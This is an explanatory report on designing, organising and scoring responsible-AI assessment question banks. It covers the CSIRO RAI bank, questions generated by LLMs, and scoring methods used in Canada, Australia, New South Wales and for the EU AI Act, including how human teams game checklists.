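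Most current tools take their vectors from a language model instead. These vectors, called embeddings, place texts with similar meanings close together, so "appeal" and "challenge" should end up near each other. Embeddings are less reliable for capturing small differences that matter. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, argue that embeddings often mix up style and substance, and that a single similarity score doesn't show which of them two texts share.

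Huang and colleagues instead have a language model score each pair of questions separately for structure (*S*₁), which includes format, grammar and shared vocabulary, and for meaning (*S*₂), which includes setting, sense and tone. The total is *S* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂, where the weights add up to 1, and someone cleaning up a bank can give meaning more weight. They designed this for educational and psychological tests, where the concern is repetitive presentation, such as a run of arithmetic problems that are all about money, and they deliberately left out the skill that each problem tests. The scoring would need to change for an assessment bank, where the important question is whether two items ask for the same fact.

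Letting software delete questions by itself is risky, as an experiment in *What Reaches Expert Review?* (Brooks, 2026) illustrates. Brooks had two language models write 32,000 statements for personality questionnaires, then filtered them using five embedding models and two methods of removing redundant and unstable statements. The embedding models gave fairly similar results overall for which statements were alike, but the choice of model changed which ones were kept. With the stricter method, any two embedding models shared on average only 41% to 57% of their surviving statements. When Brooks assembled the survivors into 40-item questionnaires for expert review, versions from different embedding models shared a median of 6 items.

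Automated filtering could also remove whole topics. Brooks started with 20 statements for each personality attribute in each run. With one embedding model, the stricter method left 119 of 1,596 attributes with no statements, compared with 27 of 1,600 with another model. The filtering did more than remove duplicates, and personality statements differ from questions about AI, so these figures don't apply directly to AI question banks. But a similar program could delete all four of the RAI bank's contestability questions without noticeably changing the total.

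Software is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. Huang and colleagues cite a study on matching test content in which the correct match was among the five most similar candidates 95% of the time. A person who compares each question with five others instead of 381 has time to read them all carefully before deciding.

### Questions written by language models

For the second version of the inclusivity bank, Shams and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title and description of each guideline with a fixed prompt. They asked the model to imagine surveying an AI practitioner on how to use the guideline, and to write at most five questions. It wrote exactly five for each of the 46 guidelines, 230 in total. The team later used the same approach on 79 challenges from its literature review and again got five questions for each, 395 in total. A guideline with one simple recommendation therefore got as many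 questions as a complicated one, so the number of questions on a subject is a poor measure of its importance.

The prompt also frames the task as a survey on how people use guidelines rather than an assessment of their system. This may have encouraged opinion questions, although the team doesn't report whether the deleted question about belief came from the model. The prompt has no rules for wording either. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving ChatGPT more explicit instructions consistently led to clearer and better-structured questions. A better prompt for a bank would include the rules above, require a named respondent and a piece of evidence for every question, and let the model stop at one question if that was enough.

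GPT-4o had a large influence on the bank. At most 128 of the 264 questions in the third version can derive from hand-written ones, so unless the team split some questions while merging, at least 136 came from the model alone. The team hoped that using a model would reduce human bias in the questions, but acknowledges that the model may have biases from its training data. All the authors reviewed every generated question, which is a good way to catch bad questions but doesn't help much in finding ones that neither the team nor the model thought of.

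Research on survey questions suggests that language models write well-formed questions fairly reliably. In *AI for Survey Design*, researchers had five models write questions about work, living conditions and politics. Their poster, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, reports that the models wrote 900 questions on 15 concepts in four subject areas, using three ways of prompting, and that 612 were valid. The way of prompting mattered more than the size of the model. The researchers scored the valid questions with the Survey Quality Predictor, a program that uses a question's form and language to estimate how well it measures something. Nearly a third of the questions were invalid and were not scored, and a well-worded question about the wrong thing could presumably still score well.

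*Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) used statistical analysis of answers to compare an established questionnaire on how aware people are of their own bodies with two versions produced by ChatGPT. The versions were worded similarly to the original but differed in dimensionality, meaning how many separate qualities the answers reflect, and in how much information they gave about people at different points on the scale. Questions that look equivalent to a reader may therefore not measure the same thing, which is a reason for caution about any question bank that its writers checked only by reading it through.

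Asking a model to improve its own questions can make them worse. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote statements about trust in the US Congress and revised them after mock interviews with simulated respondents. Then 238 Americans and 13 experts rated both versions on five-point scales. The public's average clarity rating fell from 3.16 to 2.86 after revision, and the experts' fell from 3.61 to 2.95. The experts also found the revised statements more biased.

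One expert complained that revised statements "ask about two things simultaneously". For example, the model had flagged "integrity" as too vague and replaced it with "ethical standards and transparency". Somebody who thinks Congress is ethical but secretive could answer the old statement but not the new one. Question writers often make the same mistake when they try to be precise. The inclusivity team also revised its wording after feedback from simulated personas, but changed only seven questions at that stage.

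Brooks lists other faults to look for in fluent model-written items. They may be repetitive, judge where they should describe, depend on a narrow setting, or fit a neighbouring subject better than the intended one. In a responsible AI bank, for example, a question meant to be about whether rejected applicants can appeal (contestability) may instead be about whether they understand why they were rejected (explanation).

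Models can also review questions. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports a trial on 20 questions with planted faults and 7 from an established European survey as controls. The best set-up found 75% of the faults and raised few false alarms. Checking a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. Models with downloadable weights found more faults but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

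Roberts and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had GPT-4 apply the full QAS-99 to 118 draft questions by master's students. The model found fewer problems than the students, who were reviewing their own work, and the students found fewer than an expert. The model was especially likely to miss social desirability bias, which is common in assessment questions. In an earlier study that they cite, by contrast, models flagged problems that a human expert hadn't in about 15% of cases, while the expert caught something the models had missed in about 5%. The difference may come from the prompts or from how strict the human reviewers were.

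GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may well write and review questions better. At a few dollars per questionnaire, it makes sense to have a model check every question in a bank before human reviewers do. The reviewers could then spend more time on the questions that begin with "Do you ensure".

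## Arranging the questions and choosing which to ask

Asking all 245 questions in the RAI Question Bank would take more than eight hours at two minutes each. When Lee and colleagues tried the bank on eight research projects, they had an hour and a half for each interview and chose three to five questions for each ethical principle, or about 24 to 40 in all. An assessor therefore skips most of the questions, and their labels largely determine which ones are asked.

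### The record behind each question

Every question in the RAI bank has a record. This is most of the record for the auditability question taken from ALTAI:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Accountability | Places the question under one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles |
| Category | Auditability | One of 26 themes, each belonging to a single principle |
| Sub-category | User feedback system | One of 65 narrower topics |
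| Level | 1 | Shows how broad the question is and who should get it |
| Stage | Planning | Shows when in the system's life to ask it |
| Source | ALTAI | Names the framework or frameworks it came from |

The sub-category looks like a mistake. The question is about traceability and logs, and the bank's first version had it under "traceability/logging". Anyone looking for traceability questions by sub-category in the new version would miss it.

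The other two fields are the global and internal IDs. One finished question can have several internal IDs. For example, the question about monitoring bias comes from NIST, ALTAI and the Canadian tool. Software that uses the bank can store each answer under the global ID, which is useful if the same question comes up twice.

Each principle also has one broad question, apparently in addition to the 245. The one for human-centred values is "Does the AI system respect human rights, diversity and autonomy of individuals?" The eight broad questions give a quick overview, but this one is as leading as any "Do you ensure" question.

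### Grouping questions with concept maps

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO used concept mapping to group related questions into categories and to look for gaps and duplicate categories. In the version of the method that the evaluation researcher William Trochim described in 1989, several people each sort a set of statements into groups that make sense to them. Software then maps the statements, placing two close together if many people put them in the same group, and clusters on the map become themes. Lee and colleagues don't report how many people did the grouping or how much they disagreed, so the 26 categories may reflect wide agreement or just one team's preferences.

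The map of the first version also shows how many questions each theme has, and Lee and colleagues took a high number as a sign of more potential risks. This is doubtful, because the number depends on how the team merges and sorts questions. Human wellbeing went from 71 questions in the first version to 14 in the current one, but the risks to wellbeing are very unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths.

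Some labels appear in several places. "Impact assessment" is a sub-category under both "environmental, social and human impact" and "human rights", and a whole category under "fairness". An assessor checking whether anyone studied a system's effects on people therefore has to look under three principles.

### Three levels of detail

Lee and colleagues illustrate the levels with questions about explainability. The level 1 question, for executives, is "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" At level 2, a manager overseeing the project answers "Do you design the AI system with interpretability in mind from the start?" The level 3 question, for practitioners, is whether the team researched and tried to use "the simplest and most interpretable model possible".

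These questions become more detailed, but they also change subject, from what users understand at level 1 to how the developers worked at levels 2 and 3. A team could choose the simplest model available and still give applicants explanations they don't understand, so a yes at level 3 is weak support for a yes at level 1. The level is also a better guide to who needs the answer than to who has it, since an executive is unlikely to know what all users understand unless somebody has tested it.

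A level is also supposed to show both a question's importance and its detail, which don't always go together. Whether a hiring model's training data reveals applicants' ages is a detail, but it may matter more than an executive's answers about fairness policy. The labels aren't entirely consistent either. "Do you have initial ideas for mitigations?" is labelled level 3, although it is no more technical than many of the level 1 questions.

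### A hiring system in the decision tree

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO link the questions in a decision tree, a diagram in which each choice leads down a branch. They arranged the tree by question level and sequence, rather than having software learn it from data, as is usual in statistics. The order therefore reflects the researchers' judgement, not evidence about which questions uncover the most problems.

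The assessor moves through the tree in a preorder traversal, visiting a point first, then everything down its leftmost branch, then the branches to its right. They start at the root by choosing which principles to assess, then go to the first category of the first principle and ask its level 1 question. After that, they either work through the rest of the category or move on to the next category.

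Suppose that an Australian government agency is designing a system to rank job applicants by their CVs, using a model trained on ten years of its own hiring decisions. The assessor has one afternoon. The main steps might go as follows, with the bank's questions shortened:

| Step | Place in the tree | Question or choice | Answer | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Which principles matter here? | Fairness, reliability and safety, contestability | Skips the other five |
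| 2 | Bias identification, level 1 | Does the team monitor bias in its data and models? | Yes | Opens the follow-up |
| 3 | Bias identification, level 2 | Does it assess the limitations of its data sets? | No | Notes a risk and asks the rest of the category |
| 4 | Impact assessment, level 1 | Has it considered diversity and inclusion? | Yes | Moves on, skipping most of 20 questions |
| 5 | System performance, level 1 | Has it worked out how accurate the system must be? | No | Notes a risk and skips the follow-up on measuring accuracy |
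| 6 | Right to appeal, level 1 | Can people challenge a decision? | Yes | Asks to see the procedure |

Skipping the follow-up question at step 5 does little harm. An agency that hasn't decided how accurate the system must be can't show that the system is accurate enough, so the assessor already has the important finding. The bank marks this follow-up and some others "(if yes)".

Step 1 removes far more questions, because the five skipped principles contain 167 of the 245. The assessor may have dropped the wellbeing principle because ranking CVs uses little electricity. But that principle also includes a question about evidence that the system is better than other approaches, so nobody will ask whether the agency's staff were already choosing well without the system.

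Suppose the yes at step 2 was wrong. The head of recruitment remembers a test for gender bias, but it was on an earlier model. The published description of the tree doesn't specify which answer should close a category, so the assessor has to decide. If they accept the yes and move on, they skip the other 11 questions on identifying bias, including those about gender, race and age, and about whether the system makes different decisions under the same conditions. The final report would then credit the agency with monitoring that nobody does.

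An assessor who follows the "(if yes)" label is more likely to catch the mistake, because the wrong answer leads to the next question, which the head of recruitment may be unable to answer. Lee and colleagues intend the lower-level answers to together give a crude measure for the higher-level question, but this only works if somebody asks the lower-level questions. A sensible rule would be to follow every level 1 yes with at least one lower-level question, preferably put to a different person.

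With preorder traversal, an interview that overruns may also miss contestability and accountability, because they come last in the list of principles. Asking the level 1 questions for every principle first would avoid this. Lee and colleagues did something similar in their trial, focusing on levels 1 and 2 in the first interviews and on level 3 in a second round some months later.

### Tags for stages of a system's life

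After project teams complained that some questions didn't fit their stage of work, Lee and colleagues added a lifecycle tag to each question. The stages are planning, requirements, design, implementation, testing, deployment and operation. The tags save time, because an agency that is still choosing a model can't say much about the model's performance.

However, giving a question a single stage tag can hide it at later stages. Lee and colleagues publish 28 example records, all tagged with one of the first three stages (14 planning, 10 requirements and 4 design). One of the planning questions is whether the team regularly evaluates the system for safety risks. It makes sense to plan these evaluations early, but they matter most once people are using the system. If the hiring system had been running for a year and the assessor filtered for "operation", this question wouldn't appear. Each record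 should probably have one field for when to first ask the question and another for when to ask it again.

The US military's *RAI Toolkit* also arranges its questions by stage, but recommends that users return to the tool throughout the project. At the ideation stage, a team already has to set a schedule for revisiting its risk analysis and describe how much human involvement the system will need after deployment. Australia's government used stages differently in the pilot version of its assessment tool, where a system's move to a new stage was a reason to review the existing assessment, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*. Reviewing the assessment takes more work than filtering, but an early answer is less likely to become outdated without anyone noticing.

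### Questions that fit several pillars

The inclusivity question bank has a flatter structure. Shams and colleagues describe no levels within its five pillars (humans, data, process, system and governance). An assessor who opens the process pillar therefore has 92 questions and little guidance on where to start.

The pillars overlap. Question 94, on policies for publishing anonymised training data, fits both data and governance, and Question 95, on whether a dataset is suitable, fits both data and process. The best pillar can also depend on the project, since a question about inclusive interfaces may be mainly about people in one project and technical features in another. Shams and colleagues list the overlap as a threat to the validity of their work and advise users to choose questions by context instead of keeping strictly to the pillars.

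Their own example of a hiring system follows this advice. A company finds that its system selects fewer applicants from minority groups than similarly qualified applicants from other groups. It investigates with 16 questions, ranging from number 66, on the accuracy of demographic data, to number 165, on monitoring fairness after launch. Somebody who had opened only the data pillar would probably have missed the questions on monitoring. An assessor who doesn't yet know what is wrong, as this company did, depends much more on the categories to find the right questions.

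### One category or several tags

The RAI bank assigns each category to only one principle, which keeps the counting simple and prevents an assessor from meeting the same entry twice. But people can look for a question in the wrong place. If question 94 is only under data, an assessor reviewing governance won't find it, and the agency's policy on releasing data may go unexamined.

A question with several tags comes up in both searches. It also appears twice when an assessment covers both pillars, so the software has to recognise its ID and reuse the first answer. Asking twice is sometimes useful, because it can reveal that the data engineer and the governance officer give different answers about the same policy.

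Giving a question more than one tag complicates any count or score. The five pillar totals add up to 253, so Shams and colleagues evidently count each question once despite the overlap. If 40 questions had a second tag and were counted under both, the totals would add up to 293, though the bank would be no larger. One missing policy could also lower the agency's scores on both data and governance. It is probably best to give each question one main category for counting and as many extra tags as it needs for searching.

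### Screening in the Australian government

Some tools use a short screening stage to decide whether an assessor needs the detailed questions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, provides a 12-section tool for government agencies to assess AI uses that fall under the national policy. In the first four sections, an officer describes the intended use and rates eight risks, such as unfair discrimination and loss of privacy. If all eight are low and a second officer agrees, the assessment can end there. If any is medium or high, the agency must complete the other eight sections, change the planned use until every risk is low, or abandon it.

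For the hiring system, much depends on the officer's first impression. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists recruitment among the areas that need careful attention, but doesn't treat it as automatically high-risk. The officer has to estimate how likely discrimination is and how much harm it would do. The agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* rates discrimination as minor if it affects a small number of people in limited instances, and moderate if it does noticeable harm to certain people or groups. To choose between these, the officer would need to know how the model treats different applicants. But they don't have to explain how they will measure fairness until section 5, which they never reach if they rate every risk low.

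The tool has some protection against this. The guidance tells officers to choose the higher rating when they are unsure, and one medium rating is enough to open the full assessment. Suppose discrimination and privacy are both real problems, and the officer has a 30% chance of wrongly rating each one low. If the mistakes were independent, the officer would miss both problems 9% of the time. Since the same person rates both, the mistakes are probably correlated, and the chance of missing both could be as high as 30%.

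Agencies reported 43 assessments in the tool's pilot in late 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that 22 ended at screening and 14 went further; agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. Most were probably simple, low-risk uses, but the agency also suggests that some officers knew too little about AI to recognise a risky one. Its *Findings and recommendations* reports that pilot participants made the same point, and that 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a particular challenge.

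In the pilot, officers rated each risk after allowing for planned safeguards. In the current tool, they rate inherent risk, meaning the risk with only the usual controls in place. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, an officer could have rated discrimination low because the team promised to test for bias, and ended the assessment before anyone had to explain how the test would work. The second officer must still confirm that the analysis supports the ratings, which helps most when they know more about hiring models than the first officer does.

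## From answers to scores

After an interview, the assessor has a list of yes-or-no answers, but somebody usually wants a single result. A manager may use it to decide whether to launch the system, or an official may use it to decide how much review the system needs. Any single result hides some of the answers, and the scoring rule determines which ones.

### Counting yeses against the EU AI Act

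Lee and colleagues give a scoring method for one use of the RAI Question Bank, which is to check a high-risk system against the EU AI Act. They listed 21 requirements from the Act, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight and registration in an EU database. They then matched these to questions in the bank and used 21 questions for the score. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. The total is

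*S* = Σ *wQᵢ*, for *i* = 1 to 21,

where *Qᵢ* is the score for question *i* and the weight *w* is 1 for every question. A total of 21 is "full compliance", a total from *T* to 20 is "partial compliance", and anything below *T* is "non-compliant". Users set the threshold *T* themselves.

The sum in the published formula runs from 1 to 10, which must be a mistake, because the highest possible score would then be 10. The 10 may be left over from CSIRO's framework for investors, described in *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), which has a sum of the same form for ten indicators of how well a company governs its AI.

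A more serious problem is that the formula makes no allowance for "not applicable", an answer that is supposed to exempt a question from scoring. Suppose a supplier answers yes to 18 questions and "not applicable" to the other three. One of the three might be about telling people they are dealing with an AI system, when this one never interacts with the public. The total is 18, so the system can't reach full compliance even though it meets every requirement that applies to it. If the user had set *T* at 19, the result would be "non-compliant".

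The repair is to divide the number of yeses (*Y*) by the number of applicable questions, which is 21 minus the number marked "not applicable" (*N*):

*P* = *Y* / (21 − *N*)

The supplier's score is now 18 / (21 − 3) = 1, or 100%, and the threshold becomes a percentage too. Counting each "not applicable" as a yes would also give this supplier full marks, but it would inflate the score of a system with many exemptions. A system with 5 yeses, 6 noes and 10 exemptions would score 15 out of 21, or 71%, although it meets only 5 of the 11 applicable requirements, or 45%.

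Dividing by the number of applicable questions gives teams an incentive to mark questions they failed as "not applicable". A team with 15 yeses, three noes and three exemptions scores 83%, but if it reclassifies the three noes as exemptions, it scores 100%. Each exemption should therefore have a written reason and be approved by someone outside the team. Reporting the result as "15 of 15 met, 6 not applicable" also helps, because "100%" alone doesn't show readers that there were any exemptions.

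Equal weights make scores hard to interpret even when every question applies. A system with no human oversight loses one point, and so does a system that is missing from the EU database. The supplier could probably fix the second problem in an afternoon, while the first might require a redesign. A score of 20 could therefore mean a missing registration or a serious breach, and the law doesn't let a supplier make up for either with good answers elsewhere. The investor framework has the same weakness. A company needs 8 of the 10 governance indicators for the top level, so it could fail to track AI incidents, leave AI out of its board's responsibilities and still be rated "high".

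An assessor can avoid the worst of this by listing failed requirements next to the score and withholding any favourable label until every essential requirement is met.

### Canada's weighted points

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment gives some answers more points than others, and a higher score means more risk. In the current version, the points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data contribute up to 55 of those points, and questions about the system's impact up to 52. A single question about the type of decision is worth up to 8.

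Officials set the weights by judgement. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two members of the team that runs the tool, and reports that the team sets the points for each question according to its significance relative to the others. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. This is more sensible than treating every question alike, but the weights aren't based on data about which systems went on to cause harm.

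The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way for people to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) gets 15% off its raw score, and one that earns fewer gets no deduction. The result is the current score, and its percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. A project that scores 25% or less is at Level I, the lowest. Level II, for moderate impact, goes up to 50%, Level III, for high impact, goes up to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. The government gives the bands in whole percentages, so the tool presumably rounds a score that falls between two of them.

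Suppose a federal department wants to rank housing grant applications with a system that has a raw score of 90. The table shows the result with two slightly different mitigation scores, and then what happens if the department doesn't know some facts about its data.

| Case | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 90 | 61 (79%) | 90 | 53% | III |
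| One more mitigation point | 90 | 62 (81%) | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Unknown answers worth 8 risk points | 82 | 61 (79%) | 82 | 49% | II |

In the second case, one extra point lowers the project by one level. The department has a strong incentive to find that point, and it may well choose the easiest safeguard over the most useful one. Once it has 62 points, further safeguards do not change its score. This matters because the level can affect the type of peer review and the amount of human involvement the government requires.

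The deduction does limited damage because it can lower a project by at most one level, and only if the raw score is just above a boundary. A project with a raw score above 59% but below the Level IV threshold stays in Level III even with the deduction. A department also can't lower a project's level just by putting the required safeguards in place, because it has to complete a new assessment first.

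The third case arises because the instructions tell a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, it can make a department that knows little about its data look safer than one that has investigated. Australia's federal guidance is better on this point because it tells officers to choose the higher risk rating when they are unsure. The Canadian rule does less harm if the department learns the missing facts before it repeats the assessment ahead of launch, but by then it has designed the system for the wrong level.

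The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, produced with an earlier version of the tool, gives a system used in prioritising claims for recalculation a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Nothing was deducted from the raw score, so the current score was also 30, which put the system at Level I. At that level, the government required no peer review and no notice to the people affected.

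Those people learn very little from the score itself. Kaye spoke to William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, about the assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications. Tao was surprised by an accompanying document on the tool's effects by gender, age and other characteristics. He and his colleagues learned from it that travel history and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. A lawyer can use that information, unlike an impact level, to prepare an application or challenge a refusal.

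### Rules and scores in New South Wales

Agencies in New South Wales used to grade their own risks in an assessment that took more than 40 hours, according to an official interviewed by Digital NSW, the state's digital agency. The new assessment begins with 16 questions, takes about 15 minutes and uses built-in logic to assign the risk level. Data61, which helped refine and test this logic, explains it in CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI*.

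The new framework separates intrinsic risk from design risk. Intrinsic risk exists however an agency does the job. For example, a bad ranking can harm a family on the waiting list for public housing whether it came from a caseworker, an ordinary computer program or an AI system. The level of intrinsic risk depends on the system's purpose, the people it affects and how easily someone could undo the harm. Design risk comes from choices about the system, such as how much it does without human approval, where the agency hosts it and whether people can get mistakes corrected.

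The distinction is useful because the two risks call for different decisions. Engineers can reduce design risk, for example by letting caseworkers overrule the ranking, but they can't change how much housing matters to the applicants. People who know about housing can therefore discuss whether to automate the ranking at all, while engineers work on making it safer.

Digital NSW seems to use "intrinsic" more broadly than CSIRO, to mean the risk before any safeguards. It describes the 16 questions as identifying intrinsic risk, but they include the system's level of autonomy, which CSIRO classes as design risk. Someone comparing two assessments would need to know which meaning the assessors used.

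To assign a risk level, the framework uses four layers:

| Layer | What it looks for | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic risk | Uses that involve health, safety, fundamental rights or irreversible harm, which are high-risk by default | Deciding who gets emergency housing |
| Pattern matching | Combinations of answers already known to be dangerous | Sensitive data, with no way for people to get errors corrected |
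| Safety net | High risks that the other rules may have missed, and new risky combinations | An unusual mix of outside hosting and weak human control |
| Score | The total risk, compared with the results of the other layers | Many moderate risks in a system that none of the rules picked out |

The main weakness of a sum is that good answers to other questions can make up for one dangerous combination of answers. A rule for that combination applies regardless of the other answers, but only if somebody thought of the combination in advance. The score can catch a system with many smaller problems, and a mismatch between the score and the rules suggests that a person should look at the case.

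The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The framework rates it high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must then complete privacy, cyber security and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements and submit the chatbot to the state's AI Review Committee.

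Data61 deliberately avoided questions of the form "Have you used X safeguard?" CSIRO explains that this keeps the framework adaptable and avoids duplicating other reviews. The answers to such questions can also be misleading. Asked "Have you used a privacy filter?", a team whose filter barely works will say yes, and a team whose system never handles personal data will say no. "What personal information can reach the outside supplier?" is harder to answer with empty reassurance, and it stays relevant when engineers replace filters with something better.

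This is a clear departure from the RAI Question Bank, also from Data61, in which many questions are about whether the team has some measure or mechanism in place. The departure isn't complete, because one of the framework's design risks is whether people can get a decision corrected, and a correction process is surely a safeguard. It is probably better to judge a question by whether it is about what could happen to people or only about whether the team has a particular tool.

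CSIRO's diagram of the framework shows 16 context questions in the short first stage, 349 focus questions in the second, and 32 predefined critical uses, such as health diagnosis. The tool's 365 questions make it larger than either of the CSIRO banks. Most users will see only a fraction of the focus questions, because the tool selects those that fit their earlier answers. Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024) describes this second stage as optional but recommended. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the 16 context answers.

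Those answers still come from the agency. The state presents the new method as less subjective, which is true of the calculation, since the same answers should always produce the same level. But a housing officer may report that caseworkers make the final decision when in practice they approve every ranking. The risk level would then be calculated correctly, but from an inaccurate description of the system.

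### Box-ticking

A team can usually work out which answers score well. It can then give those answers, or produce just enough paperwork to justify them, without doing the work the questions are about. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a bank of mostly yes/no questions risks encouraging this kind of box-ticking.

People who build AI systems saw the danger early. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a fairness checklist. They interviewed 14 people about how their teams dealt with fairness, then held two rounds of workshops. Participants put notes on the items they would change and coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. In the second round, they also discussed storyboards showing how a company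 might use the checklist well or badly.

Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. Fairness work in their companies depended on individuals who cared about it, and they worried about their careers or about annoying colleagues. One participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". A formal checklist item would give such a person a reason to raise concerns that didn't depend on their own persistence.

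But several participants feared that teams would complete the items superficially. One warned that an item such as "Have you met this number of things?" would be easy to game without making anything fairer. Another pointed out that product managers have incentives to look as if they have done the right thing. Participants also remembered security checklists that had given people a false sense of safety.

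The finished checklist has no numerical thresholds. Teams use it to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms and to define their own criteria for fairness, so that they have to discuss the matter. This makes the list harder to game but also harder to check, because an outsider can't easily tell a thorough discussion from a cursory one. Some participants wanted numbers because they found it hard to justify spending time and money on fairness when the work didn't improve any measure their companies tracked. One suggested giving a vice-president a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness, so that the two could discuss priorities.

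The 2020 study records what practitioners expected to happen. Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried the finished checklist with working teams. The participants had also volunteered to talk about fairness, so they were probably more conscientious than average.

Later work suggests that answers can also be superficial because general questions often fit a particular project poorly. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own setting, because general-purpose tools can lack the relevance or detail they need. For the housing office, an item about "affected groups" becomes useful only when somebody has added rural applicants, people with disabilities and families in temporary accommodation. Otherwise, a team can honestly tick the item without having thought about any of these groups.

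Canada's experience suggests that who completes the form also matters. The officials Kaye interviewed acknowledged that assessments varied in quality. Many early ones came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about human rights or administrative law. The officials thought that quality had improved over five years, and that it was better when departments worked with the central team and brought in lawyers and subject specialists. This is fairly weak evidence, since they were judging their own programme, but an engineer working alone seems unlikely to give good answers on procedural fairness.

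### Attaching metrics to the answers

CSIRO's investor framework partly addresses the problem of unsupported yes answers by having investors ask a question and then look for a number to back up the answer. Its developers, who also interviewed 28 companies, drew the 42 questions in its detailed assessment from the RAI Question Bank and adapted them for investors. The assessment also has 42 metrics, which Lee and colleagues say are meant to bring quality into the assessment and provide evidence beyond a yes or no.

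One question is whether the company has methods and metrics for measuring the risks of its AI systems. The attached metric is "Number of AI risk metrics", with a risk exposure index and a risk severity score as examples. The count can help identify a false yes, because a company that claims to measure its risks but can't name a metric probably doesn't measure them. Above one or two, though, the count indicates almost nothing about quality. A lender with 30 metrics on a dashboard that nobody opens would score higher on this metric than a competitor that has three and postponed a launch because one of them got worse.

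It is also close to the kind of item that the participant in the 2020 study expected teams to game. If investors reward companies for having more risk metrics, a company can split one into five. The framework's other published metrics for accountability have similar problems:

| Metric | Why the number can mislead | More useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI risk metrics | More metrics may only mean more reporting | A decision that changed because of one of them |
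| Number of AI incidents reported to outsiders | Zero may mean no incidents, poor detection or silence | The internal incident log, compared with what the company reported |
| Percentage of AI roles and responsibilities defined | A job description can give someone responsibility without any power | A case in which that person delayed or stopped a project |

The incident metric is the hardest to interpret, because a company that looks for problems and reports them honestly will have a higher number than one that does neither. An investor who treats a low number as good would reward companies for not looking or not reporting. Comparing reports with the internal log helps, although a company that never looks for incidents will have a short log too.

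Numbers are better evidence when they describe what happened to people. For the housing office, the share of appeals that succeeded would be more informative than the number of appeal procedures. A low share could still mean either that the rankings are accurate or that the appeal panel defers to the software, and an assessor would have to read a few of the rejected appeals to find out which.

A simple scale for evidence would improve on both the bare yes and the count. An answer could score 0 if nothing supports it, 1 if there is a written policy, 2 if records show that staff follow the policy, and 3 if the policy changed the outcome in at least one case. A company that wrote policies only for show would score just 1. Some safeguards, such as an emergency stop button, may work well but rarely or never be needed, so a successful test should count as a case.

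Assessors also need instructions on what to accept, or one may give a 2 for records that another finds inadequate. Investors who tried the framework asked for such guidance, and Lee and colleagues added it to the framework. They have not yet extended it to the whole RAI Question Bank because the bank is so large. It would make sense to start with questions where a false yes could do the most harm, such as whether the housing office's staff can set aside a ranking they think is wrong.

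## Cross-checking the questions against other frameworks

People who write a question bank have trouble seeing what it lacks, because they have already included the questions they thought of. Comparing a draft with other sources can reveal some of the gaps. CSIRO's inclusivity team compared its draft with a literature review and with the RAI Question Bank, and the RAI team compared its bank with the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

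### Triangulation in social research

Surveyors can locate a distant hilltop by triangulation, which means measuring its direction from two known points. Social researchers borrowed the term for studying one thing with several methods, observers, theories or kinds of data. For example, someone who wants to know how often caseworkers overrule a computer could interview them, read the case files and observe the office for a week. Caseworkers may exaggerate their independence, the files may omit informal changes, and people may behave differently when watched. If all three methods give roughly the same rate, it is probably right, because these unrelated faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

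The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a strict version of this idea in 1959, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods. Results for one trait should agree across methods, and results for different traits should not agree too closely just because they came from the same method. If a manager's answers to a questionnaire produce excellent scores for fairness, privacy and safety, the three scores may match only because the manager says yes to everything.

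Agreement therefore counts as evidence only if the methods could have disagreed. Reading the same case file twice proves nothing.

Shams and colleagues describe their use of the literature review as data triangulation, but they used it mainly to find more questions, and they report only the questions they added. To test their existing questions, they would also have needed to report how many had support in the literature and how many did not appear in it.

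### What each comparison added

| Bank | Compared with | Material examined | Questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Challenges in the literature review | 395 generated questions | 15 |
| Inclusivity | RAI Question Bank | 245 questions | 15 |
| RAI | EU AI Act | 25 requirements | 10 |
| RAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | 30 requirements | 22 |

The additions make up 4% of the material in the first row and 73% in the last, but these percentages aren't comparable. The inclusivity team counted questions, and each challenge produced five, so many of the questions were probably similar. The RAI team counted requirements, and one requirement can lead to several questions.

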